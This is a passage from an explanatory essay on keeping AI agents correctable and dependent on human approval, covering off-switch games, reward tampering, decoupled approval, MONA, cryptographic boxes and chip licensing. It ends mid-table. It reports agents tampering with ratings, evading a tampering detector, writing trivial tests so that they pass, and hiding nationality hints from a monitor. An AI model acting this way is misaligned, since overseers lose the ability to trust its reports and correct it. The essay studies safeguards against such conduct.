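Russell's main reply to Yudkowsky, in the same post, was that the AI in the story has a ridiculous prior, which gives probability only to paperclips in various colours. He argued that an AI that started with wide, weak beliefs would gradually learn what people want, asking permission and acting cautiously in the meantime. People might also object to its plan to stay switched on and keep watching, for instance if that used scarce resources or blocked a railway line, so it would ask about that as well. And if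 its final goal were 0.1% off, people would still get about 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could manage alone.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen well before the AI is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule we can currently write would settle on something far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten sees the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct, which seems right as far as safety goes.

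Even if Russell is right on every point, his AI would ask for less and less human input as it learned. He argues that this would be fine because the AI would have learned the right thing. Arbital agrees that a prior guaranteed to end up at human values would more or less solve the whole alignment problem. But the AI would then no longer need anything from people, and they would be relying on it having learned correctly.

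### A bug in the model

How might an AI settle on the wrong thing while still listening to people? Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single wrong sign in a program is enough. (CIRL is short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.)

An AI system has to choose between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the faulty system calculates that the risky plan is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ and still treats the human's advice as evidence about it. But it rates the risky plan above the safe one for either value of θ, so the advice never changes its choice. The system loses 50 in 5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, these losses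 come to 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the best possible outcome is worth.

Carey then tries various repairs:

- **A shutdown instruction that the system weighs up for itself.** The faulty system ignores it, for the same reason it ignored the advice.
- **Hard-coded obedience to a shutdown instruction.** This works. The human orders the safe plan first and a shutdown second. A sound system follows the first order and earns 1. A faulty one ignores it, but the second order stops it before it does any damage. The average is 0.9.
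- **The same hard-coding, with a way around the point where the button works.** The faulty system takes the detour, and the average is negative again.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** Now the sound system shuts down as well, and nobody gets anything done.
- **A reward that exactly makes up for what the system loses by shutting down.** The result depends on trifles. If the detour costs the system slightly more than it gains, the human can stop it. If the system gains slightly, perhaps by reusing the button's parts, the human can't.

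None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the system's beliefs about the reward are correct. But an off switch matters most when those beliefs are wrong. Carey concludes that the switch should depend on as little of the system as possible, ideally only on a small module that engineers can verify and that the system has no incentive to remove.

A system can also have the right goal among its possibilities and still be beyond correction for long enough to matter. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping a person to build one of two Tetris shapes. Two blocks are already in place. Putting the next one at the side suits both shapes, and putting it on top suits only the shape the person doesn't want. The person puts it at the side. If the robot assumes that people act as though they were alone, this move is twice as likely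 from someone building the right shape, who has one good move, as from someone building the wrong one, who has two. If *b* is the probability the robot gave the right shape at the start, its new probability is

2*b* / (1 + *b*)

This is above one half only if *b* was above one third, so a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape will build the wrong shape whatever the person does.

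Lazarski and Fisac fix this by having the robot treat each of the person's moves as a deliberate hint, much as in the paperclip example. The person can then redirect the robot in a single step, whatever it believed at first. Their proof covers a limited class of games, in which each goal has some action that can identify it, and the robot's list of possible goals still has to include the right one.

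### An agent that knows something the human doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani, Russell and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In this example, nothing is wrong with the agent and the human makes no mistakes.

A person wants to delete some files with an AI's help. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether it has legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

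| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person has to decide based on the version alone. The average is −1 for version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 for version 2.0, so the person agrees. Counting each refusal as 0, the average over all four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

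The AI and the person do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question is about modern code, and refuses when the version is 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best the two can do, and under this strategy the AI bypasses its off switch half the time.

An AI can always defer without loss if it knows nothing the person doesn't, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but runs one type of code without asking if the person can see the whole number. Letting the AI explain itself can also make it ask less. If it can pass on everything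 it knows, always deferring is one of the best plans. But Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which a single extra message takes the AI from always asking to almost never asking. The short reason that a purchasing agent attaches to a request is a limited channel of this kind.

The model covers a single round in which a rational human and the AI share a goal and there is no penalty for asking questions. In that setting, the person also gains when the AI skips a question. In practice, an overseer who sees an agent skip a question usually can't tell whether it had a good reason or a faulty reward function like the one in Carey's example, so it may be worth giving up some of the gain to have an agent that always asks.

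### Ways to keep the agent asking

Russell's remedy for a wrong model is a wide prior, one that rules out almost nothing. Carey objects that reasoning properly over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable, so real systems would need shortcuts, any of which could contain a mistake. Researchers have made progress on the computation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that plays assistance games in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. But those goals all belong to one game, and even a prior that large can leave out what the user cares about.

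Another reply is that people keep changing their minds, so an agent can never finish learning what they want. This reply has some merit. The purchasing agent that stopped asking at 99% confidence would grow less confident the longer it went without new information. Once its confidence fell below 95%, the point at which it is as likely to be wrong as the manager, it would start asking again, so its dependence on the manager would keep returning.

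However, an agent can deal with changing preferences by influencing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common training methods, which treat preferences as fixed, can reward a system for shaping what its users want or for keeping their current preferences from changing. An agent that has shaped its manager's tastes can predict them more easily and has less need to ask, so changing preferences help keep the agent reliant on the manager's input only if the agent isn't the one changing them.

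Paul Christiano's reply to the pessimists doesn't depend on the agent staying unsure for long. In his view, an agent can have a poor grasp of what people value and still know that they want it to stop when they press the stop button and don't want it to lie to them. If it cares about wishes like these, it will want to stay correctable because its overseers want that. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes a passage in which he says such an agent would also prefer to build successors that share its overseer's preferences, even though it doesn't yet share them perfectly. Christiano compares such designs to a ball in a basin, because an agent that starts out close enough to correctable will help to repair its own flaws and become more correctable. He thinks an assistance-game agent lacks this protection, because a slight error in how it infers people's values can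 set it against them.

If the premise holds, this answers the problem of fully updated deference fairly well. An agent that stops because people want it to stop has no reason to change its behaviour when it finishes learning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent between receiving an order to shut down and avoiding it. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares little about what people want or is badly confused about it.

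An agent might learn to care in this way through training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) finds it plausible that rewarding deference and penalizing attempts to avoid shutdown would make correctability stable. But Christiano himself grants that if an agent has to learn the attitude, it may learn it unreliably, in which case the attitude can't be relied on to protect people from unreliable learning. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which engineers test a system, find problems and fix them. On that reading, the engineers do most of the repairing and the agent only has to not interfere, so a flaw that the tests miss could stay in the system.

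Some recent proposals no longer rely on uncertainty to make an agent defer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to serve a human's interests, and that getting an agent to do so is an unsolved problem. It offers a way to modify almost any goal so that an agent pursuing that goal accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent separate values for deferring to people and for keeping its off switch working, and proves that these are enough to make it corrigible in a one-step version of the off-switch game with private information. *The Oversight Game* focuses on when to call on an overseer whose time is limited, and doesn't have the agent learn the human's preferences.

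Unlike an assistance-game agent, an agent that separately values deferring to humans would keep asking for their input after it had nothing left to learn. The proofs assume that the agent has the values its designers chose. To train an agent to have those values, developers will have to score its behaviour, often by whether people approve of it, and the agent may find ways to influence the score.

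## The case for training that does not reward tampering with approval

Developers usually fight tampering by looking for it and penalizing it, so an agent still gains reward from any tampering they miss. Some researchers want to train agents so that tampering brings no extra reward, even when nobody notices it. A purchasing agent trained this way might be able to reach the approval record and know how to change it, but training would never have made it more likely to do so. The agent would then still depend on the manager's approval, and developers would not have to foresee every way around it.

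### What an agent has a reason to influence

Everitt and colleagues, who built the grid world of rocks and diamonds, study these incentives with *causal influence diagrams*. A diagram has a square for each decision the agent makes, a diamond for each reward it is trying to maximize, and a circle for anything else that matters, such as the state of the world or the scoring rule. An arrow from one item to another means that a change in the one can cause a change in the other. (Arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it decides.)

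An agent gains from influencing something only if its decisions can affect that thing and the thing can affect its reward. So however capable the purchasing agent is, it can have a reason to change the approval record only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through the record, to a reward. Such a chain makes the incentive possible but does not guarantee it. For example, an agent whose scoring rule already gave every outcome full marks would gain nothing by changing the rule, even if it could.

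Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that turns information into a score, or the human feedback that trains the rule. The purchasing agent might delete the line of code that deducts points for unapproved orders. In *input tampering*, the agent corrupts the information that goes into the rule, perhaps by adding an approval that the manager never gave. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

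To prevent reward function tampering, designers can have the agent judge every plan by its current scoring rule. If it considers deleting the deduction for unapproved orders, the current rule still deducts points for the orders it would place afterwards, so it gains nothing from the deletion. Designers can also have the agent learn the intended rule in a way that its own actions can't bias. In an assistance game, the agent treats what people want as a fixed fact to discover. Alternatively, the agent can estimate what rule people would have given it if it had followed some harmless default policy, since its actual actions can't change what would have happened under that policy.

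To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In another version of their grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. Its beliefs should still be accurate, because it knows it put the pictures there and needs to know where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see later. Similarly, a purchasing agent that forged an approval would know that the manager never gave one. But the scoring rule depends on identifying those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are spread across a neural network's internal numbers.

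### Agents that are indifferent to correction

An agent that judges plans by its current scoring rule may still try to stop people from correcting the rule. Suppose the rule wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent foresees that a correction would make it spend its later steps removing rocks, its current rule gives it a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid, this agent leaves alone the tiles that change the rule, but it avoids the user who would correct the rule.

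*Indifference* methods remove this reason as well. The agent plans as if it would keep following its current rule forever, even though people may change the rule tomorrow. No chain of arrows then runs from its decisions through the future rule to the reward it plans for, so it has no reason to block or cause a correction. Everitt and colleagues take the idea from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who wanted agents that people could safely interrupt. MIRI had a similar aim when it tried to balance the two scores around a shutdown button, but an agent that leaves the change out of its plans doesn't need the two scores to stay equal. In the grid, the indifferent agent doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles.

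The result requires that the rule affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the rule, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect the channel through which people correct it. An indifferent purchasing agent wouldn't arrange for a software update to delete its manager's account, but it also wouldn't warn anyone if an update were about to do so. It might also sign a ten-year lease the day before the company changed its leasing policy, because it plans only for the instructions it has now. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether it matters more that the agent protects its scoring rule from accidents or that people can change the rule. For a required input, indifference seems safer, but people then have to keep the channel working themselves.

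### Decoupled approval

These designs describe what an agent should optimize when it plans. Most agents instead learn by trial and error, so Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for a change to the training process in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*.

In the model, the agent takes an action *a* in state *s* and sends a query *k*, which names an action and asks a person to rate it. The person's true rating, δ(*s*, *k*), is supposed to cover all the long-term consequences of the named action, so training only has to favour the best-rated action at each step and can ignore later ratings. But the agent's action *a* may have interfered with the ratings, so the training process may receive a number different from δ(*s*, *k*).

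No method can learn from ratings that an agent can corrupt in every possible way. If every rating arrived as a 7, for example, the ratings would contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore study one kind of corruption, in which the new state *s*′ that follows the agent's action adds some offset *c* to the rating:

received rating = δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*(*s*′)

If a button added points to whatever rating came next, the offset would depend on what the agent did but not on what it asked about.

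In ordinary training, the agent acts and then receives a rating of that same action, so an action that inflates ratings makes itself look good. One remedy is to have the agent propose each action and wait for the rating before carrying it out. That would put an approval gate at every step of training, which Uesato and colleagues consider impractical. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

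1. Draw an action *a* at random from the agent's current policy and carry it out.
2. Draw a query *k* from the same policy, independently of *a*.
3. Receive a rating of *k*, including any offset that *a* has caused.
4. Adjust the policy according to that rating, making *k* more likely if the rating is high. The rating doesn't count towards *a*.

The proof that the offset cancels is short. Write π(*k*|*s*) for the probability that the policy gives to *k*, and ∇log π(*k*|*s*) for the change in the policy's settings that would make *k* more likely. Each update is proportional to the received rating times this change. Because *a* and *k* are independent, the average update splits into two parts:

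E[(δ + *c*) ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = E[δ ∇log π(*k*|*s*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)]

The last factor is zero:

E[∇log π(*k*|*s*)] = Σ π(*k*|*s*) × ∇π(*k*|*s*) / π(*k*|*s*) = ∇ Σ π(*k*|*s*) = ∇1 = 0

Probabilities always add up to 1, so adding the same bonus to every query can't make all of them more likely. On average, the policy changes exactly as it would with honest ratings. The rater doesn't need to recognize tampering for this to work.

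As an illustration, suppose an agent can either do honest work, which people rate 1, or tamper, which they rate 0 but which adds 5 to whatever rating comes in:

| What the agent does | What it asks about | Rating received |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Honest work | 1 |
| Honest work | Tampering | 0 |
| Tampering | Honest work | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 5 |

Ordinary training uses only the rows where the action and the query match. It compares 1 with 5, and the agent learns to tamper. Decoupled approval uses all four rows. If the agent tampers with probability *p*, the average ratings are

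honest work = 1 + 5*p*

tampering = 0 + 5*p*

Honest work stays ahead by 1, whether the agent tampers rarely or almost all the time.

### Where the cancellation fails

The proof fails if the offset depends on the query. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the ratings of that same action in particular. The purchasing agent might alter the approval record and, in doing so, leave a note that convinces the manager that such alterations are routine. The manager would then think better of altering records but no better of anything else. In the example, the false 5 would now reach only the ratings of tampering:

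honest work = 1

tampering = 5*p*

Training makes tampering more common if the agent already chooses it more than a fifth of the time, and rarer if the agent chooses it less often than that. The threshold is the true advantage of honest work divided by the false bonus, so a bonus of 50 would lower it to 2%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupled approval would still work if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough, but they haven't proved it. A more capable agent could probably get itself a larger bonus, and would then have to be honest more consistently from the start for training to reduce tampering.

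Independent draws can also fail when the policy shifts during training. Uesato and colleagues tested a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, in a toy problem with true ratings of 1 and 0 and an offset of 10. When the policy leans towards tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so many of its queries about tampering arrive while the ratings are inflated. The algorithm therefore needs a correction that gives more weight to queries the agent rarely makes. With the correction, 98% of runs favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time, compared with only 15% without it.

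### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a three-dimensional simulation that stores each rating as the gap between two blocks. The agent can change its own ratings by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, it collects small apples worth 1 each and can open a door to a large apple worth 10. The large apple ends the episode, so the agent should take the small ones first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and received ratings ever differed by more than 10.

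| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
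| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

With policy gradients, the method in the proof above, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

The tampering detector was a neural network that lowered the agent's score when it detected signs of tampering and ended the episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50%. It caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that the researchers had kept aside for testing. An agent that trained against the detector learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. This behaviour is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy in a trained system, and it supports the case for removing the incentive to tamper instead of only penalizing tampering.

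The experiments had favourable conditions. A network that had already learned the task from true rewards gave the approval in place of a human. Training took around 100 million steps, far more than people could rate, though Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based systems that learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Most of the results come from only two runs per method. In a separate test on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the approver's true score on all of them, while approval of the action taken did so on 35%.

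Much of the improvement in REALab came before decoupling was added. Tampering by Q-learning agents fell from 78% to 26% when each action was rated for its long-term consequences and the agents ignored later ratings. These agents still tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to an apple, but they didn't go out of their way to reach the blocks. Later work at the same company, Google DeepMind, focused on this short-sightedness.

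### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish cheating in a single step from cheating that needs several. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, targets the kind that needs several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it:

score for step *i* = *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

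MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later:

score for step *i* = immediate reward + approval

Suppose that in March the purchasing agent asks the IT department to make "approved" the default setting on the order form. From April, every order counts as approved. Ordinary training would credit the March request with the points earned in April, making the agent more likely to do it again. Under MONA, the reward for the request depends only on what the overseer thought of it in March. The overseer probably found it a strange request for a purchasing agent to make, and doesn't have to work out its purpose.

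The causal diagrams give the same result. In the diagram for MONA, no arrow leads from a later state or reward to anything the current action is scored on, so Farquhar and colleagues can prove that the agent has no incentive to control those later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the current step. Cohen's argument about agents that secure their own reward also does not apply to agents this short-sighted.

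Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned points if it passed those tests. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, each test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across all the problems, the MONA-trained model scored lower on its own tests than the other model did on its own, but higher on tests the researchers had kept back.

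In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked Lindner, who worked on MONA, why the MONA-trained model didn't write easy tests too, since they were just as correct as hard ones and it had no apparent reason to avoid them. Lindner thought the main reason was that the language model rating the tests slightly preferred thorough ones, even though it was told to check only whether they were correct. MONA removes the reward for preparing to cheat later, but something else has to make honest work look at least a little better. Lindner expects that human overseers would usually prefer honest work, because preparations for cheating tend to look odd. Filan is sceptical that the method works in general.

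In another setting, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from its own summary. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored well above 0.4. It had learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and to use those hints when deciding. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never found any. The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's stated nationality made no difference to its decisions.

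The researchers wanted the lower score here, but MONA can also keep an agent from learning good strategies, because it excludes any strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Still, if the approval accurately reflects how well the overseer would do from each point onwards, the trained agent does at least as well as the overseer and possibly better. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

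The remaining setting was a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-examined the data the MONA team had released. Agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA never cheated and did the job as intended 99.9% of the time.

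The approval in those runs came from a policy that already did the job perfectly. Heath replaced that policy with simple classifiers trained on examples to predict good behaviour and cheating. The best resulting agent never cheated either, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. This suggests that MONA's good results depend heavily on the quality of the approval. Heath's runs don't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. They were also short, lasting at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once.

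### Can the approver see far enough ahead?

Decoupled approval and MONA both leave long-term judgement to the approver. Uesato and colleagues assume that the approver is accurate. They point out that decoupling makes the approver's job harder, because the person often has to rate an action the system did not take and imagine what it would have led to.

Approval doesn't have to be perfect. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the box-pushing grid and found that an agent could compensate by planning a few more steps ahead itself. Even when the errors were large, some planning distance gave good results without cheating. But if the agent planned too far ahead, it blocked the camera again. Random errors are also less of a problem than consistent ones, which an agent can learn to exploit.

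In MONA, helping approvers by showing them how things turned out brings the problem back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting by giving each summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model and basing the approval on how good that copy's decision was. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality in its summaries in ways that the copy picked up. Asking better forecasters has a similar risk. If the approval came from a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden hints, correctly predict a high score and bid the price up, and the overseer would unknowingly reward the cheating. A manager who rated orders only after seeing the quarterly results would also give the purchasing agent a reason to make those results look good.

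The approver therefore has to judge the future without seeing it, and can get it wrong even without tampering. Filan raises an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo about an AI that is writing a book. A person reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because it seems likely to sell, not realizing that it will be propaganda. Their approval rewards the first step of a long-term plan they wouldn't have wanted, even though the training was short-sighted. A persuasive agent could cause such mistakes on purpose.

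Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no bigger than the overseer can judge accurately. A manager can probably judge an order for 20 computers, but not a step such as "equip the new office", which could include dozens of purchases and a contract that commits the company for years. But smaller steps require more approvals, and the researchers acknowledge that a very capable agent might need very small steps.

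Even with a perfect approver, these methods change only what training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may have acquired a character that leads it to cheat without any encouragement from reinforcement learning. After training, neither decoupled approval nor MONA stops the purchasing agent from placing an order the manager has never seen. To prevent that, the company would still have to withhold the means of payment.

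## The case for keys and locks the agent cannot forge

If a company withholds its card number from its purchasing agent, the agent can't pay, whether it is honest, confused or hostile. The company doesn't have to know what the agent wants. Some researchers would make agents depend on people in this way wherever they can, using mathematics and hardware that constrain an agent whatever its goals.

Several of their proposals use *digital signatures*. The manager has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. The manager's device uses the private key to compute a signature for one specific message, such as "pay this supplier $25,000". Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If the agent changes the amount to $26,000, the signature no longer matches, and with a long enough key, forging a new one would take more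 computing power than anyone has. Even an agent that could edit the approval record freely couldn't add a valid signature for the changed payment.

### Reward tokens

Bostrom proposed cryptographic reward tokens in 2014, meant to stop an agent from securing its own reward. In John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, developers build an AI whose final goal is to receive certain long strings of numbers. They create the strings before they build the AI, store them securely, hand them over one at a time for good behaviour, and destroy them if the AI tries to take them. The AI can't award itself a token because nobody can guess a long random number.

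Bostrom would also make distant tokens nearly worthless. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the utility it could ever have (utility measures how much it values an outcome), the second gives 99% of what is left, and so on. Suppose that defecting always carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating carries a risk of at most 1%. If the remaining utility is 1, the next token is worth 0.99 and all the later ones together are worth 0.01:

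cooperating = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.99

defecting = at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.98

Even a plan that guaranteed every later token would not be worth the extra risk to the next one.

Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. The AI might worry that the people in charge of the tokens will make a mistake, fall ill or lose power, and take dangerous precautions against that. People may also be unable to tell whether its work deserves a token. The AI also has reason to cooperate only while defecting is riskier, and that may change once it can reach the stored tokens before anyone destroys them. And the lock only controls an AI that wants tokens. If Turner is right about what reward does in training, developers who hand out tokens may end up with an AI that cares about something else.

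### Running a program that nobody can read

A different proposal makes no assumption about what the AI wants. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, suggested running a dangerous AI entirely in encrypted form. The method relies on *fully homomorphic encryption*, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry had recently shown to be possible. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes it as a way to let a worker process encrypted data without being able to read it. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

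The box works roughly like this:

1. The developers encrypt the AI's code and keep the private key well away from the computer that will run it.
2. The computer runs the encrypted code, and the AI's output is encrypted too.
3. An automatic test, also running in encrypted form, checks the output.
4. The key holder decrypts a single bit, which shows whether the output passed. If it failed, nobody ever reads it.

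In Christiano's main example, the output is the code of a second AI that the test can certify as safe. The computer then runs the second AI while it is still encrypted, and the key holder decrypts only the second AI's output.

The argument that the box holds is that anything that escapes from it also breaks the encryption. If the encrypted AI could affect the outside world in some detectable way, perhaps by changing how much heat the computer gives off, an observer could tell its run apart from the run of a harmless program, and the encryption is supposed to make that impossible. Christiano's main caveat is that the automatic test must not leave the AI enough room in its output to do harm. He adds, for readers who are "exceptionally paranoid", that a computer using the private key might leak traces of it as radiation.

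In the comments, Yudkowsky objected to the test. He thought it very unlikely that people could prove that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence is safe before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano agreed that the test is the weak point of the scheme. A problem with a single answer that a program can check is much easier, because the AI can't influence people by choosing among several answers that would pass. A purchasing agent would be a poor candidate for the box, because no program can check whether an order is good for the company.

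The box is also very slow. *FHE Can't Save Us*, a LessWrong post, puts the overhead at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times the normal computation, and reports that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about 9 seconds. Even if several breakthroughs cut the overhead to 10 times, a company would need ten times the computing budget, and few would choose to spend that much voluntarily.

In July 2026, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposed replacing the encryption with *secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties each hold a piece of the program that is meaningless on its own. Suppose the secret is the number 5. Its owner picks a random line that starts at 5, such as *y* = 5 + 2*x*, and gives Alice the line's height at *x* = 1 (7), Bob its height at *x* = 2 (9), and Charlie its height at *x* = 3 (11). One point reveals nothing about the secret, because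 a line through it could start anywhere, but any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. The parties can add and multiply secrets held in this form without revealing them, which is enough to run any program.

This method needs no unproven mathematics, and in a small demonstration it ran only three times slower than the ordinary program. However, the demonstration was a simple grid game, and a large AI model needs trillions of multiplications, each of which requires the parties to exchange messages. The lock also fails if any two of the three parties collude, because they could pool their pieces and read the program.

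### Hardware that checks a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that machines require a mathematical proof before they act. Its *provable contract* is secure hardware that checks whether an action meets a formal specification and carries it out only if it does. A contract could require a valid signature, a proof that a program has some property, or both. DNA synthesis machines would not make a sequence without a proof of safety, and the chips in data centres would not run a program without one.

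The plan relies on proofs being far easier to check than to find. One widely used proof checker is only 300 lines of code. Even a hostile AI could therefore write both the program and the proof that it is safe, and people would only have to trust the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do something provably impossible. They add that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

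In 2023 the shortage of automatically written proofs looked like a serious obstacle. AI has since become much better at writing them, so the specification and the hardware now seem to be the harder problems. A payment chip could provably release money only for orders the manager has signed, but nobody can formally specify a good order. A proof also applies to a mathematical model of the chip, and somebody with a laser or a drill may attack the chip in ways the model leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro list formal models of hardware, sensors and tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

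They are wary of human key holders, whom an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail, so they prefer to fix precise conditions in advance. People would write the specification, and a further contract might set out how they vote to change it. Fixed conditions protect against a manager who gives in to pressure, but they also mean that no person judges the individual order.

### Chips that stop without a licence

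Large AI models need specialized chips, so a lock on the chips would affect almost everything that such a model does. Under *offline licensing*, a chip works only for as long as it has a current licence from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, sets out a simple version. (Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip.)

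1. The regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
2. The chip checks the signature, checks that the file is meant for this chip, and checks that nobody has used the licence before.
3. It records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops until it gets another licence.

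Petrie's example licence is for 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in about a week. The owner can carry licences to the chip by hand, so the scheme also works on machines with no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the scheme a controllable pause button for this reason. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a chip that slows down instead of stopping when its licence runs out.

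In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would apply the same idea to running AI models as well as training them. If each licence covers only a small amount of work, a model needs new permission almost continuously, and people can turn it off by doing nothing.

As of 2026, nobody has built such a system for AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms and placed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches among those that are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. A requirement that several parties sign before a training run can start is speculative, according to Ansari. Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, has keys built in at the factory and starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Ansari cites one estimate that development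 would take 18 months to 4 years, and that it would take another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use.

The United States is closer to requiring chips that report their location. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to use some method of detecting smuggling, though Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic inspections would be enough to comply. The bill was still under negotiation in November 2026. The industry's trade group has called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking a chip doesn't stop it from working, though, so it provides supervision rather than dependence.

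### Locking a check or locking the computation

How much a lock protects depends on what is missing when people withhold the input.

| Design | What happens without the input | What a bypass has to do |
|---|---|---|
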